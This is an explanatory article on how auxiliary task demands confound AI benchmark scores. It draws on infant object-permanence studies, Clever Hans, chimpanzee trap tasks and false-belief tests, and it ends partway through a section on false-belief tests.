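# Task demands as confounds in AI benchmarks and evaluations

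## What a task demand is and how it distorts a test score

An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires that is not part of the ability the tester wants to measure. For example, a history exam written in English tests whether students can read English as well as whether they know history. Developmental psychologists use the idea to explain why a child can fail one version of a test and pass another. Researchers who evaluate AI face the same difficulty, because they too see only answers and want to infer what produced them.

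Most AI evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark's name usually refers to something general, such as reasoning, but its scores come from particular questions in a particular format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Just over half (53.4%) came with any evidence that they measured what their makers claimed. The review also found that 21.1% required at least some answers in a structured format such as JSON, a data notation in which one misplaced bracket can make an answer unreadable to the scoring program. That figure doesn't show how many points models lost to such errors.

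### Ability, demand and difficulty

The target ability, which psychologists call the construct, is the ability the tester wants to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to distinguish a test's demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers or a wider range of operations make the test more difficult because each item requires more arithmetic, so 4,816 + 9,377 is more difficult than 7 + 5. Presenting 7 + 5 as a picture, or as a story about two children pooling their marbles, keeps the arithmetic the same but changes the demands, because the test-taker must first interpret the picture or read the story.

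A version of a test with fewer demands is not always easier, and Hu and Frank prefer to call it purer. For example, familiar content can make a word problem easier than the bare sum, but the score then partly reflects that familiarity. Hu and Frank concede that their notion of a demand is informal. Psychologists who study children can point to memory, attention or the ability to hold back a response, and they know roughly how each develops. No comparable list exists for language models, so Hu and Frank treated demands as low when a test resembled the model's training or narrowed the range of possible answers.

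Educational testing already had terms for how task demands distort scores. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called reliable differences in scores that come from something other than the construct "construct-irrelevant variance". A heavy reading load in a chemistry test, for example, lowers a weak reader's score every time, so retesting does not remove the error as it would average out the noise from a bad night's sleep. Messick called this kind of error construct-irrelevant difficulty. Errors can also raise scores, which he called construct-irrelevant easiness, as when stray clues in the wording help some people to the right answer or a pianist taking a sight-reading test already knows the piece.

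A test can also leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. Bean and colleagues give the example of AI benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, a mathematics exam. Candidates sit the AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on such a benchmark would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

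Whether a requirement is irrelevant depends on what the tester claims the score measures. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that an American council of mathematics teachers had defined. For the same reason, Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. Disputes about demands therefore mix an empirical question with a conceptual one. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) separates the two by calling a demand genuine if it degrades performance and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. An experiment can show that a requirement degrades performance, but showing that it lies outside the ability takes an argument about what the ability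 is.

### A worked example: one format, two models

Suppose that models A and B each solve 90% of a set of problems, and that the scoring program accepts an answer only in a certain format. Model A handles the format 95% of the time and model B 50% of the time. If solving and formatting are independent, the score is the product of the two rates:

- Model A: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86%
- Model B: 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, or 45%

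A reader of the results would think A is nearly twice as good at the problems as B, although the two models are equally good at them. A tester who measured B's formatting rate separately could divide 45% by 50% to recover the 90%, but this works only if B's formatting failures are independent of its wrong answers. B would score 50% if its formatting failures included every problem it got wrong, and 40% if they included none of them.

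The demand gap is the difference in score between a low-demand and a high-demand version of the same test. Researchers often measure it in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, because a rise from 98% to 99% halves the failures, while a rise from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. A success rate of 90% corresponds to log odds of 2.20. The format lowers model A to 1.77, a gap of about 0.4, and model B to −0.20, a gap of 2.4. Hu and Frank also found a wider gap in the less capable model in most of their comparisons of small and large models.

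Unequal task demands can change how models rank as well as the gaps between their scores. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on ordering tasks, in which a model works out a sequence from pairwise comparisons. Across matched versions with the same logical form, a change of vocabulary was enough to alter the ranking.

### Competence and performance

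The idea of a task demand rests on a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of it in concrete situations. Performance would reflect competence directly only in an ideal speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distractions and lapses of attention. One of his examples begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Most listeners lose track of who did what. With pencil and paper they can work out that the students recognized a boy and that the boy pointed out a man, and the rules of English give the phrase its meaning just as they do for simpler ones. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to factors such as memory and counted the phrase as grammatical.

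Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that anyone who compares people with machines should distinguish performance from competence, as researchers on infants and animals already did. He called this a species-fair comparison. It can support the conclusion that an ability is present or that it is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they expected nothing to happen, but they also stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. Firestone infers that they have expectations about gravity and lack only motor control, though this inference depends on what one thinks a long stare means. The chimpanzee Nim is an example of a missing ability. Chimpanzees do not have the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but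 never acquired the syntax. Because signing did not require him to speak, his failure was better evidence that he lacked the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This avoids a separate dispute about what a machine "knows" and seems the better definition for machines, but it depends heavily on what counts as "ideal". For example, a person with a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, but few people would credit the person with the multiplication. Any aid that a tester adds may remove an obstacle or supply part of the ability, and the definition alone isn't enough to determine which.

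### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the text supplied by a user or tester, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the model's probability for a whole word or sentence. A tester with access to these probabilities can read them directly, without having the model write anything.

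A model can favor the right answer over a wrong one and still rarely write it. Suppose that a model gives 10% to the right answer and 2% to a tempting wrong one, and spreads the other 88% over different continuations, such as a restatement of the question. The right answer is five times as likely as the wrong one, but the model will write something else in nine attempts out of ten. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the prompt's format, the division of text into tokens and constraints on the output among the factors that can affect a model's performance. Some of these have no close human counterpart. For example, a model may be asked about the letters in a word that it receives as one or two tokens.

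A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It helps because a standard model does only a limited amount of computation per token, and theoretical work cited by Millière and Rathkopf shows that many problems with a long sequence of steps cannot be solved in a single pass. The model can read the steps it has already written and build on them, much as pen and paper help someone who cannot do a long multiplication mentally.

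### Three auxiliary factors

Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary factor for anything outside the target ability that can lower a model's performance. Task demands are the most familiar kind. Suppose a researcher tests a model's sensitivity to grammar by giving it two numbered sentences and asking for the number of the better one. This adds a task demand, because the model must also interpret the question and turn its judgement into a digit.

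A model may also be allowed too little computation while answering, whatever form the question takes. Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, score higher on hard mathematics and science problems when they may write more. This result alone does not separate the effect of more calculation from the skill of putting reasoning into words. An experimental model called Huginn does separate them, because it repeats an internal calculation and writes no steps. In one test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With the same model and sentence, Huginn favoured "jars" for the blank after a few repetitions and the correct "glow sticks" after more.

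Mechanisms inside a model can also interfere with one another. Researchers have seen this in networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Such a network first memorises the answers to its training problems and later forms a general method. Until further training removes the memorised answers, they interfere with its results on new problems, so the network does badly on the test even though it contains a working method for addition. Rewording the questions would not reveal this; the researchers had to examine the network's internal workings. It is much less clear how often anything similar happens in large commercial models, since the networks studied learned a single narrow task.

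### Failure taken as absence of the ability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. The more often test-takers with the ability fail anyway, the weaker a failure is as evidence that the ability is missing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much weaker.

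Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of having the ability, that able models pass the test only 40% of the time because its format makes them fail, and that models without the ability pass 5% of the time by luck. Out of 100 able models 60 fail, and out of 100 unable ones 95 fail. Able models therefore account for 60 of the 155 failures, so failing the test lowers the chance that a model has the ability only from 50% to 39%. If the tester removes most of the demands, so that able models pass 90% of the time, they account for only 10 of 105 failures, and the chance after a failure drops to 9.5%.

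The calculation doesn't justify blaming every failure on task demands. Someone who defends a model after a bad result needs a reason to think that models with the ability being tested would pass only 40% of the time. The obvious way to get one is to remove the suspected demand and show that scores rise. If scores don't rise and the defender keeps proposing new demands, their case gets weaker each time, as the example of Nim suggests.

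### Success taken as presence of the ability

Passing a test is weak evidence of an ability when those without the ability often pass too. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping his hoof. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that observers first suspected his trainer of a hoax. But Hans could perform with the trainer absent, and an official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine.

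In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the controls that overturned this verdict. He held up cards with numerals. In some tests the questioner knew the number, and in others nobody present did. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For sums, the horse's owner, Mr. von Osten, whispered one number into his ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the two men knew the numbers. The horse's task was the same in both conditions, so an extra demand on him could hardly explain the drop.

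Pfungst then used large blinders to find out which sense was involved. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort did not cause the difference in accuracy. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. Questioners involuntarily bent forward very slightly after asking, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads slightly upward when he reached the right number, which stopped him.

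A control can easily fail, as it may have in an earlier round with smaller blinders. In 39 of that round's 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as though the horse needed no visual signal.

Hans's 98% was therefore no evidence that he could read, because a horse that read the numerals and a horse that used a shortcut would both have passed about 98% of the time. AI models also have shortcuts, such as test questions that appeared in their training data or regularities in a benchmark that give the answer away. Mitchell thinks AI researchers largely neglect to design controls against them.

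### A difference between tasks taken as two mechanisms

A system can pass one task and fail another while using the same mechanism for both, so the difference doesn't establish that the mechanisms are separate. Model B in the worked example solves the bare problems and the formatted ones in the same way, but it would score 90% on the bare problems and 45% on the formatted ones entirely because of the formatting.

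Neuropsychologists, who infer the structure of the mind from the effects of brain damage, look for a stronger pattern called a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task A and passes task B while another does the reverse. A single weakness cannot easily produce this pattern, so it is taken as evidence that the two tasks rely on separate mechanisms. Chater challenges that inference in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* with a case in which the mechanisms behind A and B overlap almost completely. In an everyday version, people answer the same sums either aloud or in writing. Someone who has lost their voice fails the spoken test and passes the written one, and someone with a broken hand does the opposite. This is a real double dissociation, but both people add in the same way and differ only in whether they can speak or write. Two language models with opposite results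 on text and image versions of the same puzzle could likewise differ only in how well they read text and images.

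## Classic failures of infants and animals

Object permanence is the understanding that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied his own children closely, concluded that babies lack it for most of their first year. When he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, babies younger than about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although babies of that age can lift a cloth and grasp a toy.

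Piaget knew that young infants sometimes seem to understand that hidden objects still exist. For example, a five-month-old who drops something while holding it out of sight will stretch out an arm to get it back. Piaget thought the baby was only extending an earlier action, because the baby tried nothing else when that action failed. An older baby whose ball has rolled behind a cushion will lift the cushion, pull it aside or feel behind it, and Piaget took this variety of methods as the sign of object permanence.

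To retrieve a toy hidden under a cloth, a baby must lift the cloth in order to grasp the toy, which psychologists call a means–ends sequence. As Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) pointed out in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Piaget himself had found in his work on movement that babies begin to combine actions in this way at about nine months, which is also when they begin to search. A younger baby might therefore know where the toy is but be unable to combine the actions needed to get it.

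### The A-not-B error

Infants who have begun to search for hidden objects make another mistake, called the A-not-B error. *Neural Markers of Attention at 6 Months Associate With Later Attentional Control Performance* describes a typical procedure. An infant sits on a parent's lap facing two wells 18 cm apart. An experimenter puts a toy in one well (A), covers both and distracts the infant for two seconds, and then the parent lets the infant reach. After two correct reaches in a row, the experimenter hides the toy in the other well (B) while the infant watches. Many infants reach for A again. Researchers have read this error as evidence about two different abilities. Piaget took it as a sign that infants' understanding of hidden objects was still fragile, while the more recent study used the task to measure control of attention.

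The psychologist Adele Diamond attributed the error to limits on memory and inhibition, since the infant has to remember where the toy went last and hold back a reach that has just succeeded. *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997) reports her finding that infants younger than seven and a half months made the error after waits of less than two seconds, while twelve-month-olds could wait more than ten seconds without making it. Diamond also noticed that infants sometimes reach for the wrong place while looking at the right one.

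Even older children make the error if the wait is long enough. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, Zmyj, Prinz and Daum (2015) hid the cups behind a board for five seconds, and 13 of the 22 children searched at A at least once after the object had moved to B. So the age at which children "pass" depends partly on the delay the tester chooses. Zmyj and colleagues also cite evidence that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region associated with working memory, impairs macaques on a delayed version of the task.

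The evidence that the error comes from a failure of inhibition is weaker. Infants make the error even if they have only watched someone hide and reveal the toy at A, without reaching for it themselves. They also sometimes reach for A when the toy is plainly visible at B, but when Sophian and Yengo added a third location, infants who erred with a visible toy chose the third location as often as A. Munakata and colleagues conclude that such reaches may be random mistakes rather than failures to suppress a habit, and that a failure to inhibit a learned reach cannot fully explain the error.

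### Looking instead of reaching

Baillargeon and colleagues removed the need to reach. They placed a box behind a screen that lay flat on the floor of a small stage, then raised the screen like a drawbridge to hide the box. In the possible event, the screen turned 120 degrees and stopped when it met the box. In the impossible event, it turned the full 180 degrees, as if the box were gone, then swung back to reveal the box in its original place. The experimenters created the illusion by using a one-way mirror to switch unnoticed to an identical stage without a box.

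Before the test, infants repeatedly watched the screen make a full 180-degree swing with no box present, until their looking time had fallen by at least half. Infants who followed only the screen's movement should then look longer at the 120-degree swing, because it was new, whereas infants who remembered the box should look longer at the 180-degree swing, because the box should have blocked it.

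The 21 infants, who averaged about five and a half months old, looked longer at the impossible event. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box to one side of the screen's path, and they showed no overall preference, so the full swing was not simply more interesting to watch. Baillargeon (1987) used a similar test in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* and found the effect in infants as young as three and a half months.

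These results made it unlikely that infants fail to search because their memory is very short. The screen reached the box about three seconds after hiding it, and few search tasks require infants to remember an object for much longer. Baillargeon and colleagues thought that infants fail Piaget's test because they cannot yet put two actions together.

### Perceptual preference or knowledge

An infant may look longer at something for reasons unrelated to knowledge of physics. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) familiarized each of 36 infants with one of three displays: a screen making a full swing with no block, a short swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. The infants then saw all three displays and a short swing with no block. Infants who understand that solid things block each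 other should look longest at the impossible event, whichever display they saw first. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that looking times instead depended on the infants' preferences for novel and familiar displays.

The impossible event in the 1985 experiment repeated the swing that infants had just been watching, so infants who had not quite tired of it might have looked longer because it was familiar. The control experiment counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since those infants were equally familiar with the full swing and did not prefer it overall. It does not rule the explanation out completely, because in the first pair of trials, control infants who saw the full swing first did look longer at it.

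A similar dispute arose over whether infants prefer helpful characters. Mitchell recounts a 2007 study in which infants watched one wooden puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then usually reached for the helper. Other researchers noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, infants tended to choose the hinderer instead. The original study's lead researcher objected that the new scenes obscured the climber's goal, but a replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper.

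Measuring a different response has not settled whether infants represent hidden objects either. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured infants' pupils, which widen at unexpected events, instead of their looking time. It found that 18-month-olds expected hidden objects to be there, but found no such expectation at ten months. However, ten-month-olds usually do search for a toy under a cloth. If searching requires representing the toy, then the pupil test produced a false negative, and it can't be trusted to show that younger infants lack the ability either. That would weaken the support some would see in this result for Bogartz and colleagues.

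### Teaching infants the missing action

Munakata and colleagues tested the means–ends explanation by teaching seven-month-olds the action they would need. Infants practised pulling a towel until they could bring a toy on its far end within reach. The experimenters then placed a screen in front of the toy, transparent on some trials and opaque on others. The action was the same on all trials, so infants whose only difficulty was the action should have done equally well with either screen.

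Infants sometimes pull towels for fun, so the experiment included trials with no toy. The difference between trials with and without a toy measured how much the toy guided the infants' actions. Two further experiments replaced the towel with a button that dropped a ledge, sending the toy down a ramp under the screen. The percentages below are the share of trials on which infants successfully pulled the towel or pressed the button.

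| Experiment | Transparent, toy | Transparent, no toy | Opaque, toy | Opaque, no toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 73% | 33% | 46% | 36% |
| Button | 54% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Button, equal training with both screens | 67% | 41% | 51% | 50% |

Infants acted more often when there was a toy to get if the screen was transparent, but the toy's presence made little or no difference if the screen was opaque. Having infants use a button ruled out the possibility that they thought the opaque screen was a wall they couldn't pull a toy through. The last experiment also ruled out the possibility that they had learned to use the button only for toys they could see.

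Only 12 infants completed each experiment, and nine or ten more in each never learned the action. The infants who did learn it were probably the better planners of their age, which makes poor planning a less likely explanation for their failure with hidden toys. They also did not seem to lack motivation, since in the last experiment they pressed the button on half of the opaque trials, but they pressed it as often when there was no toy. Planning may still be an obstacle for many infants, but removing it was not enough to produce successful search.

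### A single representation of varying strength

Munakata and colleagues proposed that the ability itself comes in degrees. On their view, an infant represents a hidden object when some of the brain cells that responded to the visible object stay active. Experience strengthens the connections that maintain this activity, so the representation becomes stronger over months. A weak representation may be enough to make an infant expect the object and look longer when something contradicts that expectation. Reaching may need a stronger one because it is more complex, takes more effort or develops later.

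Suppose an infant represents a hidden toy with a strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that looking longer requires a strength of 0.3 while reaching requires 0.7. The infant passes the looking test and fails the reaching test, and a single representation explains both results. A few months later the strength is 0.8 and the infant passes both. Because the infant's object permanence grew gradually, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the younger infant "really" had it.

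The same numbers can fit the effect of delay. If the older infant's representation loses 0.05 per second, it falls below the level needed for reaching after two seconds and below the level needed for looking after ten. The idea also explains why five-month-olds will reach for an object in a dark room but won't yet retrieve one from under a cover. In the dark they see nothing, but a cover gives them a visible surface where the toy used to be, and this may compete with a weak representation of the toy. If reaching in the dark requires only 0.4, an infant at 0.5 succeeds.

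To check that learning could produce this pattern, Munakata and colleagues trained a small neural network on a simulated scene in which a barrier slid in front of a ball and then back. At each step the network predicted what would be visible next, and training adjusted its connections to reduce the error. While the barrier covered the ball, the network received the same input as if there were no ball, so it could predict that the ball would reappear only by maintaining internal activity that represented it. This activity grew stronger with training and weakened the longer the barrier stayed in place.

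They then gave the network a second output to represent reaching. It drew on the same internal activity but started training later and learned at a tenth of the rate. For a time, the first output distinguished a hidden ball from no ball, while the second could only distinguish a visible ball from no ball, a pattern much like that of a seven-month-old. The researchers then froze the connections to the second output and continued to train the rest of the network. The network's responses to hidden balls improved about as much as those of an unfrozen network, so a stronger representation alone can turn failure into success.

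The simulation shows that one representation could be enough, but not that infants have only one. The researchers did not simulate actual reaching, and they designed the second output to be slow. They acknowledge that looking and reaching might use separate representations in two visual pathways of the brain, and they had no data favouring their account over that one.

The thresholds also need independent support, because a researcher who is free to choose them after seeing the results can explain almost any order in which infants pass a set of tests.

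Munakata's related model explains the A-not-B error without assuming that a separate faculty of inhibition fails. It distinguishes active memory, which is continuing brain activity that represents the toy at B, from latent memory, which is a lasting change in connections, left by earlier trials, that favours A. If the active memory of B has a strength of 0.6 when the toy disappears and the latent memory favouring A has a strength of 0.4, an infant allowed to reach at once chooses B. After a wait that lowers the active memory to 0.3, the infant chooses A.

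### The denial of a separate competence

Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues (1999) treated the A-not-B error as a product of the whole situation, including what the infant sees, how it is sitting and where it has just reached. Each reach towards A makes another one more likely. Seeing the experimenter hide the toy at B makes a reach towards B more likely, but this effect fades during the delay. They rejected the idea that an infant has a store of knowledge about objects that a reaching test reveals well or badly.

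They supported this view by changing features of the task that have no obvious connection to knowledge of hidden objects. Infants made the error even when the experimenter hid nothing and only drew attention to one of two lids. They made it less often if they changed posture between the A and B trials, for example from sitting to standing. Standing up is unlikely to teach an infant that objects persist, but it could weaken the influence of earlier reaches made while sitting.

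*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* lists many other details that matter, including the distance to the hiding places, how distinctive the covers are, whether the infant is looking for food or a toy, and how much the infant has crawled. A psychologist who believes in a separate competence could call all of these auxiliary demands. Smith, Thelen and colleagues would reply that no competence remains once the demands are taken away. On their view, an infant's "knowledge" of the toy is what the infant does with eyes, arms and memory on a particular occasion.

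This claim is more radical than saying that the test is unfair. If they are right, no version of the task isolates what infants know, and distinguishing competence from performance doesn't help explain the A-not-B error. But their experiments concern only that error, and they are less useful for explaining the drawbridge results, where infants have no history of reaching. The finding about lids shows that infants can make the error without a hidden object, but the same infants may still represent a hidden object when there is one.

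### What would tell the accounts apart

On the traditional view, infants have object permanence early but something else prevents them from using it. Removing that obstacle should therefore make them as successful with hidden toys as with visible ones. The experiments with towels and buttons suggest that difficulty with planning is not the obstacle. Seven-month-olds might still have the principle but forget the particular toy, and Munakata and colleagues accept that an account based on memory, attention or mental capacity might fit the results. They object that such accounts do not explain why infants improve with age, because they do not explain why memory or capacity improves.

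If infants use one representation of varying strength, whatever strengthens it should help with every task that uses it. Extra experience of toys disappearing and reappearing should improve both looking and reaching, even in a new posture. The account also predicts a fixed order. With the thresholds in the example, any infant who reaches correctly for a hidden toy should also show surprise when one vanishes. Even one infant who reliably did the first but not the second would be hard for the account to explain. The ten-month-olds in the pupil study hint at such a case, but that study measured a different response and did not test the same infants on search.

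Smith, Thelen and colleagues would expect improvements to be more specific to the task and the infant's posture. Practice at reaching for hidden toys while sitting might help an infant little when standing, and might not affect the same infant's looking times at all. The evidence from lids and posture fits their account best, although Munakata's latent memory account could also explain it if earlier reaches leave traces that depend on posture. Munakata and colleagues describe their approach as consistent with Thelen and Smith's idea that knowledge depends on experience and the body. They differ mainly in holding that learned representations guide behaviour.

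The most direct test would be to halt the development of one infant's representations while its reaching continued to improve, and to do the reverse in another infant. Researchers can do this with neural networks but not with children. Bertenthal and Longo (2002) blamed the stalemate on the theories, most of which they thought were too vague to yield specific predictions. They also complained that much of the research demonstrated a theoretical position instead of testing one.

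None of these experiments settles whether object permanence is innate. Spelke (1998) argued that infant studies had not yet ruled out any position on how much knowledge of objects depends on experience with them, from entirely to not at all. Munakata and colleagues built a network that learned everything from experience, but they allow that infants might be born with a tendency to act as though objects persist.

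### Macphail's hypothesis about animal intelligence

The same problem is harder to solve in comparisons between species, because the test-takers differ in so many ways. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. He argued that when a rat learns a task and a goldfish does not, the cause may be perception, movement or motivation. The goldfish may see the signals poorly, find the required response awkward or care too little about the food. Macphail attributed humans' advantage to language.

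The hypothesis is hard to refute because a species difference counts against it only if the experimenter has ruled out every such cause. A researcher can vary the fish's hunger, the brightness of the signals and the size of the reward. If the fish still fails at every setting, those explanations become less likely, but a defender of the hypothesis can suggest another. Every test requires perception, movement and motivation, so no result can settle the argument.

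Evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Suppose rats and goldfish learn a simple task equally fast, but only the rats learn a harder one that uses the same signals, response and food. Poor eyesight or weak appetite should have slowed the fish on both tasks. A defender of the hypothesis would have to explain why the obstacle affected the fish only on the harder task.

Comparisons with humans have often been unequal in more obvious ways. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes studies in which children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. The chimpanzees also had to deal with another species and unfamiliar artificial objects, while the children dealt with other humans and objects familiar from their culture. Buckner thinks researchers overlook such differences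 because they have an inflated picture of human thought and assume people would do well without this support.

Comparisons between people and image-recognition programs have made a similar mistake by giving the two different tasks. Some programs confidently label patterns that look meaningless to people, and critics took this as proof that machine vision is utterly unlike ours. But the programs had to pick a label from a fixed list, while people could call the pattern nonsense. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a list too, they guessed the programs' labels with high accuracy. The programs may have been picking the label that each pattern most resembled, which people had not been asked to do in the earlier comparisons.

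### Chimpanzees and the trap problem

In the trap-tube task, an animal must use a stick to move food out of one end of a clear tube without letting it fall into a trap in the tube's floor. Most chimpanzees did badly, and one explanation was that they do not understand why food is lost when it moves over a hole. The task also requires an animal to guide the stick while keeping track of the food and the trap.

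Seed and colleagues (2009) built a version of the trap task in which chimpanzees could move the food with their fingers instead of a tool, and chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap. The food could still fall into the hole, so the earlier failures were poor evidence that chimpanzees cannot take account of a trap. Using the stick was an auxiliary demand in a test of whether chimpanzees understand traps, but it would be part of the target ability in a test of whether they can plan how to use a tool around an obstacle.

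The chimpanzees that succeeded without the stick might have understood that food falls into holes, or they might have learned over many trials to push the food away from a particular shape. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by changing how the trap looks but not how it works, and by adding a hole that looks like a trap but lets the food pass. An animal that relies on appearance should fail with the unfamiliar trap and avoid the harmless hole.

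## False-belief tests for children and for language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict what people will do. Psychologists usually test it with a false belief, because a child can pass a true-belief test without considering beliefs. If Sally correctly believes that her marble is in the basket, a child who knows it is there can predict where she will look. The child needs to consider Sally's belief to predict where she will look only when that belief is wrong.

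As with infants' search for hidden objects, children pass the standard false-belief test at a fairly predictable age, but some researchers claim to find an understanding of false beliefs much earlier by using simpler tasks or measuring where infants look. Researchers have given the same stories to language models, which has revived the dispute about task demands.

### The story of Sally and Anne

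Scott and Roby (2015), in *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task*, recount the best-known version, called the change-of-location story:

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her marble.

Children from about the age of four say the basket. Younger children usually say the box, and many psychologists concluded that they cannot yet represent a false belief.

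To answer correctly, the child must also follow the story and remember who saw what. They must then interpret the question, decide to answer it and choose a response, while keeping Sally's belief in mind. They must also hold back their knowledge of the marble's true location, which the question brings to mind.

The question "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is slightly ambiguous. It could mean where she ought to look, or where she will have to look in the end to find it. Scott and Roby cite evidence that young children do better if the experimenter asks where Sally will look *first*. The extra word removes a task demand by making the question clearer, and it doesn't reveal what Sally believes.

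Even adults find it hard to set aside what they know. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment by Birch and Bloom in which adults estimated where a mistaken character would search for an object. Those who knew where the object was gave that location too high a probability. Whether holding back one's own knowledge is an auxiliary demand is partly a conceptual question. Someone who could never do it would hardly understand other people's beliefs, but a child who usually can and sometimes blurts out the true location may still understand them.

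### Two reasons to abandon the test

Bloom and German (2000) argued that psychologists should stop using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind, partly because passing it requires other abilities. One piece of evidence came from a test that has the same structure but doesn't involve beliefs. An experimenter photographs a toy with an instant camera and then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the toy is in the picture. Three-year-olds often fail this test as well.

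The photograph test is an imperfect match for the false-belief test, however, because Sally's belief is false, while the photograph accurately records an earlier moment. Children might find the photograph question confusing for reasons that don't apply to the question about Sally, so similar failure rates on the two tests do not show that children fail both for the same reason.

Bloom and German's second objection was that theory of mind involves more than understanding false beliefs. A two-year-old who understands that people want different things, or that someone is only pretending, already has part of the ability. In Messick's terms, the first objection is that the test contains construct-irrelevant difficulty, and the second is that it underrepresents the construct. The objections are independent, so removing the test's auxiliary demands would not address the second.

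### The evidence from 178 studies

If task demands alone explain why three-year-olds fail, the difference between younger and older children should disappear in easier versions of the test. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) tested this by combining 178 studies. It compared versions that differed in features such as whether someone moved the object to trick the protagonist, whether the child helped to move it, and whether it was still there when the experimenter asked the question.

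Some of these features raised scores, but for younger and older children alike. Across countries and versions of the task, children went from scoring below chance to scoring above chance during the preschool years. Wellman and colleagues concluded that this shift reflects a real change in children's concept of belief, not an artefact of the task.

The size of the improvement at each age helps show whether younger children have the concept. If an easier version of the task doubled the odds of a correct answer, three-year-olds who scored 20% would then score 33%, and five-year-olds who scored 80% would score 89%. The demand gap would be the same at both ages, about 0.7 in log odds, and most three-year-olds would still fail. If the younger children had the concept and failed only because of the task's demands, they should gain more than the older ones and score above 50%.

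A child who had lost track of the story and guessed between the two locations would be right about half the time. Three-year-olds did worse than that because they systematically chose the marble's true location. Their below-chance scores count against general confusion as an explanation, but not against the possibility that three-year-olds understand Sally's belief and cannot resist pointing to the marble.

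The improvement with age is also less decisive than it looks, because memory, language and self-control improve during the same years. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, describe the two remaining accounts. Either children have the concept early and later acquire the skills to use it in the test, or the concept itself changes. The meta-analysis also covered only the versions that researchers had tried by 2001, so removing several demands at once might still succeed where removing one had not.

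### A test that two-and-a-half-year-olds pass

Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) designed such a test, which Scott and Roby describe. Children looked at a picture book about Emma, who put an apple in one of two containers and left. Her brother Ethan found the apple and took it away. When Emma returned, the children saw a picture of each container and had to point to where she would look. Because the children didn't know where the apple was now, its real location couldn't distract them.

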